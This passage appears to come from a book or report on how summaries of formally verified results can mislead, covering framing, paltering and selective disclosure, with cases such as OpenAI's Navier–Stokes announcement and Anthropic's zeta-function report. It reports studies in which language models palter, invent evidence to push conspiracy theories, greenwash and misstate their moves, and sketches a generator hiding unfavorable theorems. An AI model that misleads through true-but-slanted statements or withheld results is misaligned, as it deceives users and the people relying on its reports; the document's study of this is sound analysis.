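The scheduler's two summaries differ by a few words, but framing in published research more often involves what is emphasized. Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of such framing on expert readers in a randomized trial known as SPIIN. They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the experimental treatment had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome. Each abstract gave the results a favorable slant, for example by dwelling on secondary outcomes. The researchers rewrote each abstract to remove the slant. Of 300 clinicians, half read an original abstract and half read a rewritten one.

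The clinicians rated how much the treatment would benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The average was 0.71 points higher for the slanted abstracts (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). This effect is modest, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and the interval only just excludes zero. Readers of the slanted versions were not simply fooled, since they also considered the trials less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article.

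A second trial was less alarming. Shinohara and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Overstated Abstract Conclusions on Clinicians*, gave several hundred clinicians in Japan an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. The two groups did not clearly differ in how beneficial they thought the treatment was, and those who saw the overstatement found the conclusion less valid. Clinicians who can see the main result may discount an author's enthusiasm. Readers of a Lean release often can't, because the main result is in code they don't know how to read. Medical journals responded to slant with reporting rules for abstracts, which a later section covers.

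### Slant in summaries by language models

A model-written summary can be slanted even if nobody intended it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the source, such as "the drug reduces symptoms" where the researchers had written that it reduced symptoms in the patients they studied. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies increased overgeneralization.

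Some of these broad sentences are probably false, which makes them mismatches of the kind described in the previous section. Others are true but leave out the limits of the evidence, as a summary of a theorem might leave out one of its hypotheses.

Alessa and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured changes in tone rather than scope. They compared model-written summaries with their sources, including product reviews, and found that the summary changed the sentiment in more than a fifth of cases. For instance, a summary could make a neutral review sound positive even if each of its sentences had some basis in the original.

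Both studies used models that are now outdated. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate textbook statements into Lean far more faithfully than their predecessors did, so they may also write better summaries. But faithful translation is not good evidence of even-handed emphasis, because summarizing, unlike translating, requires deciding what to leave out.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement

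For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main Navier–Stokes equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an external force such as gravity. The famous question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description of a prize problem that the Clay Mathematics Institute posed in 2000, asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

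| Option | Setting | External force | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A flow that repeats periodically in space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | A smooth force is allowed | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
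| D | A flow that repeats periodically in space | A smooth force is allowed | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |

Fefferman offered four options to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem. They are not two pairs of opposites, since A and C could both have turned out to be true, with unforced fluids always behaving well and some forced ones breaking down. A blowup that needs a force proves C but leaves A open. A blowup without any force would prove C and also refute A, because zero counts as a smooth force.

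OpenAI's system proved C and D with a nonzero force. OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), explains what the force contributes. A mathematician can put any incompressible flow and pressure into the left side of the equation and define the force f as the result, so the equation holds automatically. It is hard to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f stays smooth, because terms that each become infinite must cancel almost perfectly. Without a force, they would have to cancel exactly.

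Many specialists cared more about the unforced case. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who accepts that the Clay Institute's problem is settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who with Diego Córdoba developed the method of building a force to produce a blowup, agreed that most other groups had been studying flows without a force. Córdoba defended the force, arguing that every known fluid is subject to some external force. But the force in the proof is very special, and Córdoba's point does not imply that gravity could also produce a blowup.

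Fefferman, who wrote the official problem, told Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was thrilled. He also said that mathematicians prefer to study fluids without a boundary because, if a singularity still forms, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". People who prefer the unforced case could give a similar reason.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the announcement of September 8, has a neutral title. The announcement opens by offering "a solution" to the problem, then states that the equations "can develop a singularity in finite time". It does not mention a force there or in the section explaining the problem, where the question is whether a singularity can develop "even when the motion starts smoothly". A reader who stopped there would reasonably suppose that a fluid can develop a singularity without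 one.

The following section, "The result", corrects this impression. OpenAI states that the fluid "has a smooth force applied to it", names options C and D, and links to the official problem. Further down, it distinguishes forced from unforced versions of a related result. OpenAI deserves credit for telling anyone who reads the whole page exactly which statements the proof establishes. However, OpenAI does not mention that A and B were still open. It also says that A and B would yield "a proof" and C and D "a disproof", which makes the two pairs sound like opposites. C disproves the claim that smooth solutions exist for every smooth force, but it does not disprove A.

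The paper follows the same order. Its abstract describes a solution that "starts from rest" and develops unbounded velocity, but doesn't mention a force until the introduction. An expert would notice at once that there must be a force, because a fluid at rest stays at rest without one. But "starts from rest" could make the result sound even more striking to a newcomer, as if still water might erupt by itself.

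Omissions from the first lines matter because other people repeat those lines. Smithsonian Magazine quoted a post in which OpenAI announced "a solution" to "one of the deepest problems at the frontier of mathematics", and the quoted text again did not mention the force. *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (Freiberger, 2026), an article for a University of Cambridge outreach magazine, quoted the announcement's second sentence and never mentioned the force. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and did not mention the force either. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) reported that the problem had "apparently been settled" and did not say which option OpenAI had proved. These were short statements, so the omissions may be due more to brevity than to OpenAI's wording.

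Some outlets did better. Quanta Magazine explained forcing about halfway through its article. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, published on the first day, opened by calling the equations "fundamentally flawed" but said that the problem was solved as written, though not as many experts imagine it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* identified forcing as the crux but mixed up two results on the Euler equations, the version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity. It credited the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster with the unforced result, which OpenAI's agents had produced. Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved the forced one.

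Critics also chose what to emphasize. Howlett called option C a loophole, reported a new proof that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force, and concluded that the result would never answer the question mathematicians really care about. This was a fair account of the method, but a hurried reader might have inferred that the unforced question was out of reach. Two months later, on November 20, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had proved blowup without a force and formalized the proof in Lean. Their method differed from OpenAI's. They built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby.

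OpenAI's opening sentence about the equations is therefore true today even in the sense that its September proof did not support, but that doesn't make it a better description of that proof.

### Anthropic's report on the zeta function

A month before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Anthropic published a result related to an equally famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on one vertical line. An employee asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving it. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The Lean version of the proof passes comparator.

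Saying that "two-thirds of the zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis" could exaggerate the result by suggesting that two-thirds of a proof is done. The share is a limit over more and more zeros, so even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis. If about 1,000 of the first million zeros were off the line, 10,000 of the first hundred million, and so on, the share on the line would approach 100% and the hypothesis would still be false. An equivalent description of the new bound, that up to 32.8% of the zeros might still be off the line, gives a more sober impression.

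Anthropic puts the limits first. It opens by stating the request, saying that Claude did not succeed, and describing the new bound as progress on "a related problem". A few lines later, it says it does not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. It never explains why a larger percentage would not amount to a proof, but a reader who remembers only the first screen would still have the right idea. Anthropic also names the mathematicians whose results Claude combined.

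The report has its own slant, but it concerns Claude rather than the theorem. It calls the original task "an unreasonable challenge", which excuses the failure. It credits Claude with "courage" for one step in the argument and suggests that Claude, "like many of us", underestimates the pace of AI progress. Readers can recognize these as a company's opinions about its product, and none of them would lead anyone to misjudge what the proof establishes.

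The bound soon became obsolete. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records a November 20 announcement that a proof of the full hypothesis had been "found and formally verified".

### Fair and slanted wording

OpenAI could reply that no description is neutral, since every title leaves something out and every first sentence puts one fact ahead of others. Even calling a problem "solved" implies a view of what matters. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding. By that standard, an announcement that leads with the solution has the wrong emphasis whether or not it mentions a force.

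A speaker's choice of frame can also be informative. McKenzie and Nelson (2003), in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, found that people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had been full before. Listeners can infer this from the wording, even though "half full" would be logically equivalent. Responding to the frame is sensible if the speaker chose it for that kind of reason. A buyer who reads "guaranteed in 95% of hours" may similarly infer that 95% is good for a scheduler. If the generator chose the phrase only because it sells, that inference fails, even though the sentence is still true.

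Neutrality is impossible, but it does not follow that all wordings are equally good. One workable test is to compare a description with a version that includes the omitted fact. If adding the fact would take only a few words and would change what many of the intended readers believe or decide, the shorter version is slanted. The test does not depend on the writer's intent, and it can be run as an experiment, much as Boutron and colleagues did with abstracts.

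Under the standard, it is better to describe the scheduler with both figures and the condition: "Answers within 200 milliseconds when no more than 1,000 requests are waiting; the queue passes that limit in about 5% of hours, or eight hours a week." Some readers will still react to whichever number comes first, but they won't have to work out the other.

The opening of OpenAI's announcement is mildly slanted because it leaves out the external force, though the page as a whole is fair. The omission doesn't matter to readers who want to know whether the proof meets the official terms, since option C allows the force. But it misleads readers who want to know whether a fluid can blow up on its own, until they reach the section on the result. The announcement was for the general public, most of whom would have had this second question in mind if they had any. Adding "under a smooth external force"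 to the second sentence would have served both groups. The headline asking whether OpenAI solved the "wrong" problem has the opposite fault, since it could lead readers to think that the proof missed the official target.

OpenAI only had to give readers the fact they needed to apply either Silvestre's ranking of the cases or Córdoba's. This would not have required it to agree with Silvestre about which case matters more.

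A weakness of the standard is that "many of the intended readers" is an empirical matter, and writers usually guess at it. Navier–Stokes announcements could also mention that the fluid in the theorem fills infinite space, or that real fluids consist of molecules. Each addition would change somebody's mind, but an opening that included them all would be unreadable. Choosing among them requires knowing the audience, and experts may judge badly because, to them, "starts from rest" already implies a force.

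## Paltering: misleading readers with true statements

A slanted description can give readers the wrong sense of proportion without making them believe anything false. A buyer who reads that the scheduler's speed is "guaranteed in 95% of hours" can still work out that 5% of hours have no guarantee. Paltering goes further by using true statements to create a false impression. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, give an example from their own lives. One of them makes furniture, and his friends know it. When a friend admires the workmanship of his store-bought desk, he says "thank you", and the friend concludes that he built it.

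According to Schauer and Zeckhauser, a liar intends to deceive, says something literally false, and leaves the listener with a false belief. A palterer has the same intention and achieves the same result without saying anything literally false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) also distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, in which the deceiver silently lets a mistaken belief stand. Schauer and Zeckhauser had counted some of these silences as palters. The narrower meaning is more useful for summaries because it separates misleading text from withholding whole results, which the next section covers.

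The request scheduler can illustrate all of these. Suppose the generator has logs from a trial in which 2% of requests took longer than 200 milliseconds, all of them while more than 1,000 requests were waiting. The logs are consistent with the theorem, which covers only shorter queues.

| Practice | What the generator writes | Is it true? | What the buyer may wrongly believe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
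| Lie | "No request was late." | No | That no request was late |
| Palter | "No request was late in any verified condition." | Yes | That no request was late |
| Lie by omission | Nothing, although the buyer has said that no request was late | No statement to judge | That no request was late |
| Equivalence framing | "Guaranteed in 95% of hours" | Yes | Not necessarily anything |

### How a true sentence conveys a false one

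The philosopher Paul Grice explained the mechanism in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). People in a conversation normally expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as needed. Listeners use these expectations to infer things that the speaker never said, which Grice called implicatures. If a teacher says that some students passed, listeners infer that others failed, since a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would have said so. The teacher could add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction, so the inference isn't part of the sentence's literal meaning.

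A buyer who reads "No request was late in any verified condition" can reason in the same way. The buyer wants to know whether requests will be late in use, and the sentence is relevant only if it helps to answer that. The generator has the logs, and if they showed late requests, a helpful summary would mention them, because few other facts matter as much to the buyer. The summary mentions none, so the buyer concludes that there were none. This reasoning is sound if the writer is cooperative, but here the conclusion is false.

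The wording also helps mislead the buyer. "Any" suggests that the proof covers several conditions, but it covers only queues of up to 1,000. "Verified" limits the claim to those queues, but it also sounds like praise. Even without the trial logs, a buyer could wrongly conclude that the proof covers busy hours.

The summary means that no request has both a queue of at most 1,000 and an answer time of more than 200 milliseconds. This is logically equivalent to the formal statement, so a tool that compared the summary with the Lean code would correctly report that they match. A writer can produce a sentence like this from any theorem with a condition by replacing the condition with the word "verified". The sentence is faithful to the theorem but can still mislead. Adding "but 2% of requests were late when the queue was longer" would cancel the implicature.

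Many people consider misleading someone less serious than lying, perhaps because the listener draws the false conclusion. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that a palter can do as much harm as a lie and may be the greater social problem, because people are more willing to palter than to lie and palterers are harder to catch, since they can claim that the listener misunderstood. This argument is especially strong for verified results. Anyone who reads Lean can expose a false description of a theorem by pointing to the code, but they can't expose a palter this way because its statements match the code.

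### What people gain by paltering

Rogers and colleagues tested how willing people are to palter by asking 550 online participants to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems. One group could tell the truth or lie. The other could tell the truth or palter by replying that the car drives very smoothly and started without trouble in freezing weather last week. Telling the truth gave participants a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus, paltering 60% and lying 80%. Although lying gave a better chance of the bonus, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

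In another experiment, 80 students each negotiated face to face to sell a piece of land. The buyer, working for the researchers, planned a commercial development, which made the land much more valuable. When the students asked about the plan, the buyer admitted it, lied about it, or paltered by saying something like "We have only ever developed residential property before." Students who heard the truth would accept $53.6 million on average, compared with $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. Students who heard the palter trusted the buyer about as much as those who heard the truth, and only 8% of them realized what the buyer was planning.

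The students changed their opinion when they learned the facts. On a seven-point scale of honesty, they gave the truthful buyer 6.0, the palterer 3.0 and the liar 2.3. Rogers and colleagues conclude that paltering damages a reputation about as much as lying. The gap between the palterer and the liar was not statistically significant, but with fewer than 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

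The gain was less clear when 98 pairs negotiated online. When they reached a deal, buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more in game money than buyers told to answer honestly. But 15% of the palterers' negotiations failed, compared with 2% for the other group, and with failed negotiations included, the two groups earned about the same. The palterers rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway, perhaps because they thought any true answer was honest.

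Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, 52% of whom said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 21% who said the same of outright lies. There is more reason for caution about this survey than about the experiments. A Harvard investigation concluded that one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, where her co-authors report who handled the data for each study, three of the four say that Gino helped collect data for the survey but not for any of the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

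Palterers seem to be less comfortable when they have been asked a direct question. In another experiment, participants imagined having paltered about a car's engine. Those whose buyer had asked about the engine rated themselves as less ethical than those whose buyer had only mentioned it (2.7 versus 3.4 on a seven-point scale). Readers usually get a summary before they have asked anything. The scheduler's buyer would do well to ask, "Was any request late, under any conditions?", since a truthful answer would have to mention the 2%.

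### A language model limited to accurate claims

Language models can mislead people in a similar way. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it was true. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again.

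The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first two, the researchers explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they withdrew that permission and told the model it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". Another AI system with web access then rated the accuracy of the model's factual claims.

| Model and instruction | Participants | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
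| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.55 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

The accuracy instruction more than halved the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories and had little effect on its ability to argue against them. But the model still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues explain this by distinguishing local truth, the truth of each claim in an argument, from global truth, the truth of the argument's conclusion. For instance, a model could mention that NASA no longer has the original tapes of the first moonwalk but omit that other recordings survive. The claim about the tapes is true, but a listener might take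 it as evidence that the landing was faked.

A delivery with a checked core has the same two levels. Lean's kernel can firmly establish the local truth of the scheduler theorem, but whether the company should adopt the scheduler is a question about the conclusion. A summary can lead readers to the wrong answer even if it contains only the theorem and other true statements.

The average rise in belief of 4.55 points understates how persuasive the model was when it did argue for the theory. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest, roughly two-thirds of the effect without the accuracy instruction. However, the model may have argued for the theories with the most true evidence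 in their favor, so it might have been less persuasive on the others.

Ordinary falsehoods may also explain some of the rise. The conversations contained about 12 checkable claims each. If 5.9% of these were false and the errors were spread at random, about half of the conversations would have included at least one. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 5.1 points in the third experiment in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. This is the study's best evidence that true statements misled participants, but it is not conclusive. Even those conversations could contain a false claim, and participants may have responded to the model's confident manner as well as to its evidence.

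The comparison between 4.55 and 11.9 points has other weaknesses. Costello and colleagues recruited participants separately for each experiment, and those in the third were on average about 11 years younger than those in the second. The researchers did not register the third experiment in advance and describe its results as exploratory. Their automated fact-checker also rated only 91% of the theories false, so a few participants may have moved toward the truth. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain away such a large drop, but the exact size of the remaining effect is uncertain.

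In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four later models, which the researchers again allowed to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
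| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, so participants who talked to it became more skeptical. The other three models persuaded people, but they made so many false claims that the results are better evidence about lying than about paltering. Of those three, Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect and made the fewest false claims, which suggests that more lies don't necessarily make a model more persuasive. Costello and colleagues did not test any of the four under the accuracy instruction. A more capable model would probably have more true facts to mislead with, but it might also be more likely to refuse.

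The experiments also show how paltering makes correction harder. After each conversation in which a model argued for a theory, another model rebutted the false claims. In the first two experiments, this brought belief in the theory below its starting level. A palter contains no false claim to rebut, so whoever corrects it has to notice which fact is missing and supply it.

### Training on human approval

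Costello and colleagues told their models what to argue, while Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined whether models mislead people without such an instruction. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for its truth. Paltering is one of the four forms Liang and colleagues looked for, along with empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims.

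In Liang and colleagues' main test, a model acts as a shopping assistant. It sees a list of each product's features, while the customer sees only the prices and has to ask about the rest. They compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The ratings rewarded immediate satisfaction. After the training, more than 80% of answers received the top mark, but paltering became 57.8% more frequent. On two other sets of questions, it increased by only 7.9% and 4.1%.

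One customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the three models on sale had one, and the cheaper cost $302. The third cost $268, but the product list did not give its filter type. Before RLHF, the assistant recommended the $302 model. Afterward, it recommended the $268 one as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement". This is literally true, since an unspecified filter might be a HEPA filter, but a customer would assume that the assistant had reason to think it was one.

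Liang and colleagues present this answer as an example of paltering, but the assistant also called the vacuum cleaner "a popular choice among our customers" without evidence. Their category therefore includes answers that mix true and unsupported statements. RLHF also increased plain falsehoods. When Llama-3-8b had information that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterward.

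Paltering was also the most harmful of the four forms after RLHF. Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse off customers were when an answer contained each form, holding the other three constant. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 after it on their scale of customer benefit, while the loss from unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. These are statistical associations, and palters may have been more common for products that were bad choices anyway, which would exaggerate the estimated harm.

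Asking models to reason step by step before answering consistently increased paltering and empty rhetoric, with paltering by GPT-4o-mini rising by 11.5%. This test used a separate set of scenarios, many of which gave the model something to sell, such as a used car with engine trouble. Step-by-step reasoning may have given the model more opportunity to find a flattering way to present the product, but Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

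All of these figures depend on how well anyone can recognize a palter. Another model, o3-mini, labeled the answers, and Liang and colleagues compared its labels on 30 scenarios with the judgments of 10 people per scenario. People barely agreed about paltering: their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority in 70% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed.

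The low agreement is not surprising, because the human judges saw only the conversation, not the facts the assistant withheld. A person reading the vacuum cleaner conversation alone could not know that the list omitted the filter type. Customers are in the same position, as are people who read a summary of a Lean proof but can't read the code. If these people can't reliably recognize palters, a developer can't assume that a lack of complaints means its summaries are fair.

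The models in this study date from 2023 to early 2025, and the ones it trained with RLHF were small even then. The results show that rewarding immediate approval can teach a model to palter, but they don't measure how often current systems palter when they describe proofs.

### Corporate climate reports

Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, studied writing closer to the summary of a technical result. They took 100 European companies' answers to questions about their targets for cutting emissions and told GPT-4o-mini to "greenwash" them, making the companies seem more environmentally driven. The model rewrote each answer three times, once freely, once under an accuracy rule, and once under the same rule with a length limit. The accuracy rule forbade it to present planned actions as completed or targets as results.

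GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 2.96 and the free rewrites 3.59. Rewrites under the accuracy rule averaged 3.52, which preserved almost nine-tenths of the gain. Adding the length limit lowered the average to 3.20.

Not all the rewrites were true, so these numbers don't establish that a writer can greenwash almost as well with the truth as without it. Some rewrites included invented figures despite the accuracy rule. In one case, a company had said only that it wanted to use 25% less refrigeration gas. The version written under the rule added, "We are implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies". The company had never said this, though the addition arguably obeys the letter of the rule because it does not turn a plan into a result.

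The shortest rewrites are a better test of what accurate wording can do, because Chuang and colleagues found only improved grammar and stronger language in them. These rewrites scored 0.24 points higher, which may partly be because their English was clearer, and that isn't misleading. The same model did the rewriting and the grading, so the study doesn't show what an investor would have believed. It does show that a writer can follow a narrow rule about accuracy and still add claims that nobody has checked.

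### Does a model have to intend to mislead?

Schauer and Zeckhauser define paltering as intentional. That makes sense for a person selling a car, who knows the engine is faulty and chooses words to hide it. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything in this sense. If it can't, this definition would mean that a model never palters, even when its readers are misled.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, keep intention in their definition of deception and try to infer it from behavior. They give models pairs of equally difficult logic questions and check whether they consistently favor one kind of answer. They also check whether a model gets a hard question wrong but a simpler version right, which might mean it knew the correct answer to both. They acknowledge that neither sign is enough on its own, since the first could come from an honest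 but systematic mistake and the second from a guess. Both tests depend on wrong answers, so they would miss paltering.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, use a definition of deception from research on animal behavior that does not mention intention. A sender deceives when a receiver acts on a signal as though it meant X, X is untrue, and the sender benefits. The scheduler summary meets this definition if a signal's meaning includes what it suggests as well as what it states. The buyer acts as though no request was late, although some were, and the generator benefits because its program is adopted. In their experiments, however, they counted as deceptive only messages in which a model misstated its move in a simple game.

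Researchers could still adapt those experiments to study paltering. All 18 models misstated their moves in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more often when it could earn them points. Researchers could similarly give a model the scheduler theorem and the trial logs, once with an incentive to make a sale and once without, and then ask readers of each summary whether any request had been late. If readers were misled mainly when the model had the incentive, researchers could attribute the wording to the incentive without settling whether the model intended to mislead.

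Liang and colleagues did something close to this. They told models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests, and paltering by GPT-4o-mini rose by 9.7%. They argue that a model has an "effective intent", meaning whatever outcome it in fact prioritizes. In support, they measured how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs, using the formula

BI = 1 − |r|,

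where r is the correlation between the probability that a model gives a statement when asked about it directly and whether it asserts that statement to the customer. A score near 1 means that its claims have little to do with its beliefs. RLHF raised the score by 0.285, which suggests that the model still knew the facts but had become less committed to reporting them. The measure can't detect a careful palterer, though, because everything that a palterer asserts matches what it believes.

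A definition of paltering that ignored intention entirely would be too broad, since almost any true sentence will mislead somebody. For example, Quartz accurately reported that the Lean proofs were "fully verified", which could mislead a hurried reader. Calling this paltering would be odd, because Quartz had no apparent reason to want the misunderstanding. Taylor and Bergen exclude such cases by requiring that the sender benefit, which can be judged without knowing what the sender was thinking.

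Late requests cost the company that buys the scheduler the same amount whether or not anyone meant to mislead it. Intention matters more for deciding who is to blame. If a model learned to palter in training, its developer may not have wanted that or even known about it. But a developer that learns buyers misread "in any verified condition" and keeps the phrase because it helps sales is paltering in Schauer and Zeckhauser's original sense, even though a model wrote the sentence.

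## Choosing which valid results to show

A generator can also mislead readers through selective disclosure, which means showing some valid results and withholding others that bear on the same decision. Lean's kernel checks each proof on its own, so it cannot detect when the generator has left others out. Unlike paltering, selective disclosure works even on readers who ignore the summary and study every line of code they receive.

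### Four wins out of twelve

Suppose the company considering the request scheduler already has an older one, and the generator proves twelve theorems comparing the two. Each theorem covers one pattern of traffic, such as a steady stream of small requests or a sudden burst of large ones, and establishes which scheduler has the shorter worst-case response time. The new scheduler has the shorter time in four theorems and the older one in eight. The generator delivers only the four that favor the new scheduler, each with a proof that Lean accepts.

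A trusting reader treats the four theorems shown as typical. If the reader starts out thinking every share of wins from 0 to 100% is equally likely, seeing four wins out of four raises their estimate to (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 83%, while the true share among the twelve is 33%. Someone picking four of the twelve theorems at random would have a 1 in 495 chance of drawing exactly the four wins.

If the generator proved twelve comparisons but showed only four wins for the new scheduler, a suspicious reader who knows the total can infer that the other eight were losses. Another win would have strengthened the generator's case, so it would have been shown. Without the total, even a suspicious reader can conclude only that the new scheduler sometimes wins, because the four wins could come from four comparisons, twelve or a thousand.

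The total isn't enough to make the decision either. If the four patterns on which the new scheduler wins make up 90% of the company's traffic, it may well be the better choice, and reporting only the score of four to eight would be misleading in the other direction.

### When silence gives bad news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a seller may be unable to hide anything by staying silent. The argument assumes that buyers can verify whatever the seller discloses, and that they know what information the seller has and which way the seller wants to sway them.

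Suppose the generator can either disclose and prove its number of wins, from 0 to 12, or say nothing, and the buyer considers every number equally likely. A buyer who hears nothing might guess the average, which is 6. A generator with 7 or more wins would then do better by disclosing them. Once the buyer realizes this, silence means 6 or fewer wins, with an average of 3, so generators with 4, 5 or 6 wins disclose too. Silence then means 3 or fewer, with an average of 1.5, so generators with 2 or 3 wins also disclose. A generator with 1 win does the same, and only a generator with no wins has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unraveling.

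The same reasoning applies to a list of theorems. If the buyer knows which twelve comparisons the generator made, the buyer will assume any missing one was unfavorable, and the generator gains nothing by leaving it out. Lean fits the argument's first assumption unusually well, since anyone can check a disclosed theorem with almost no effort, but the other assumptions are harder to meet.

### Why silence often works

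*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers investors who don't know whether a company's manager has any information. A silent manager might be hiding bad news or might have nothing to report, so investors have to allow for both.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the scheduler has a quality score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and that with probability p the generator has proved what the score is. The generator discloses any score above some cutoff t and hides the rest. The cutoff must equal the buyer's estimate after silence, because a generator with a higher score would gain by disclosing and one with a lower score would lose. This gives

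t = [(1 − p) · ½ + p · t · (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p · t].

The numerator adds the average score of generators with nothing to show, ½, to the average score of those hiding something, t/2, each weighted by how often it occurs. The denominator is the total probability of silence. The solution is t = √(1 − p)/(1 + √(1 − p)). When p is 3/4, t is 1/3, so one in three of the generators that have a proof hides it. A generator with a proved score of 0.1 stays silent, and the buyer estimates its score at 0.33. Full unraveling returns only when p is 1.

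The buyers in Dye's theory are right on average, but Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that real people often aren't. In their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or send nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Everyone knew these rules, so receivers should have taken silence to mean 1.

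Instead, senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and receivers who got no number guessed too high on average. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and they withheld more often when they expected higher guesses. Receivers became more skeptical when they got repeated feedback about the hidden numbers.

Movie audiences seem to make the same mistake. Distributors sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens, presumably because they expect bad reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office than similar films that critics had seen.

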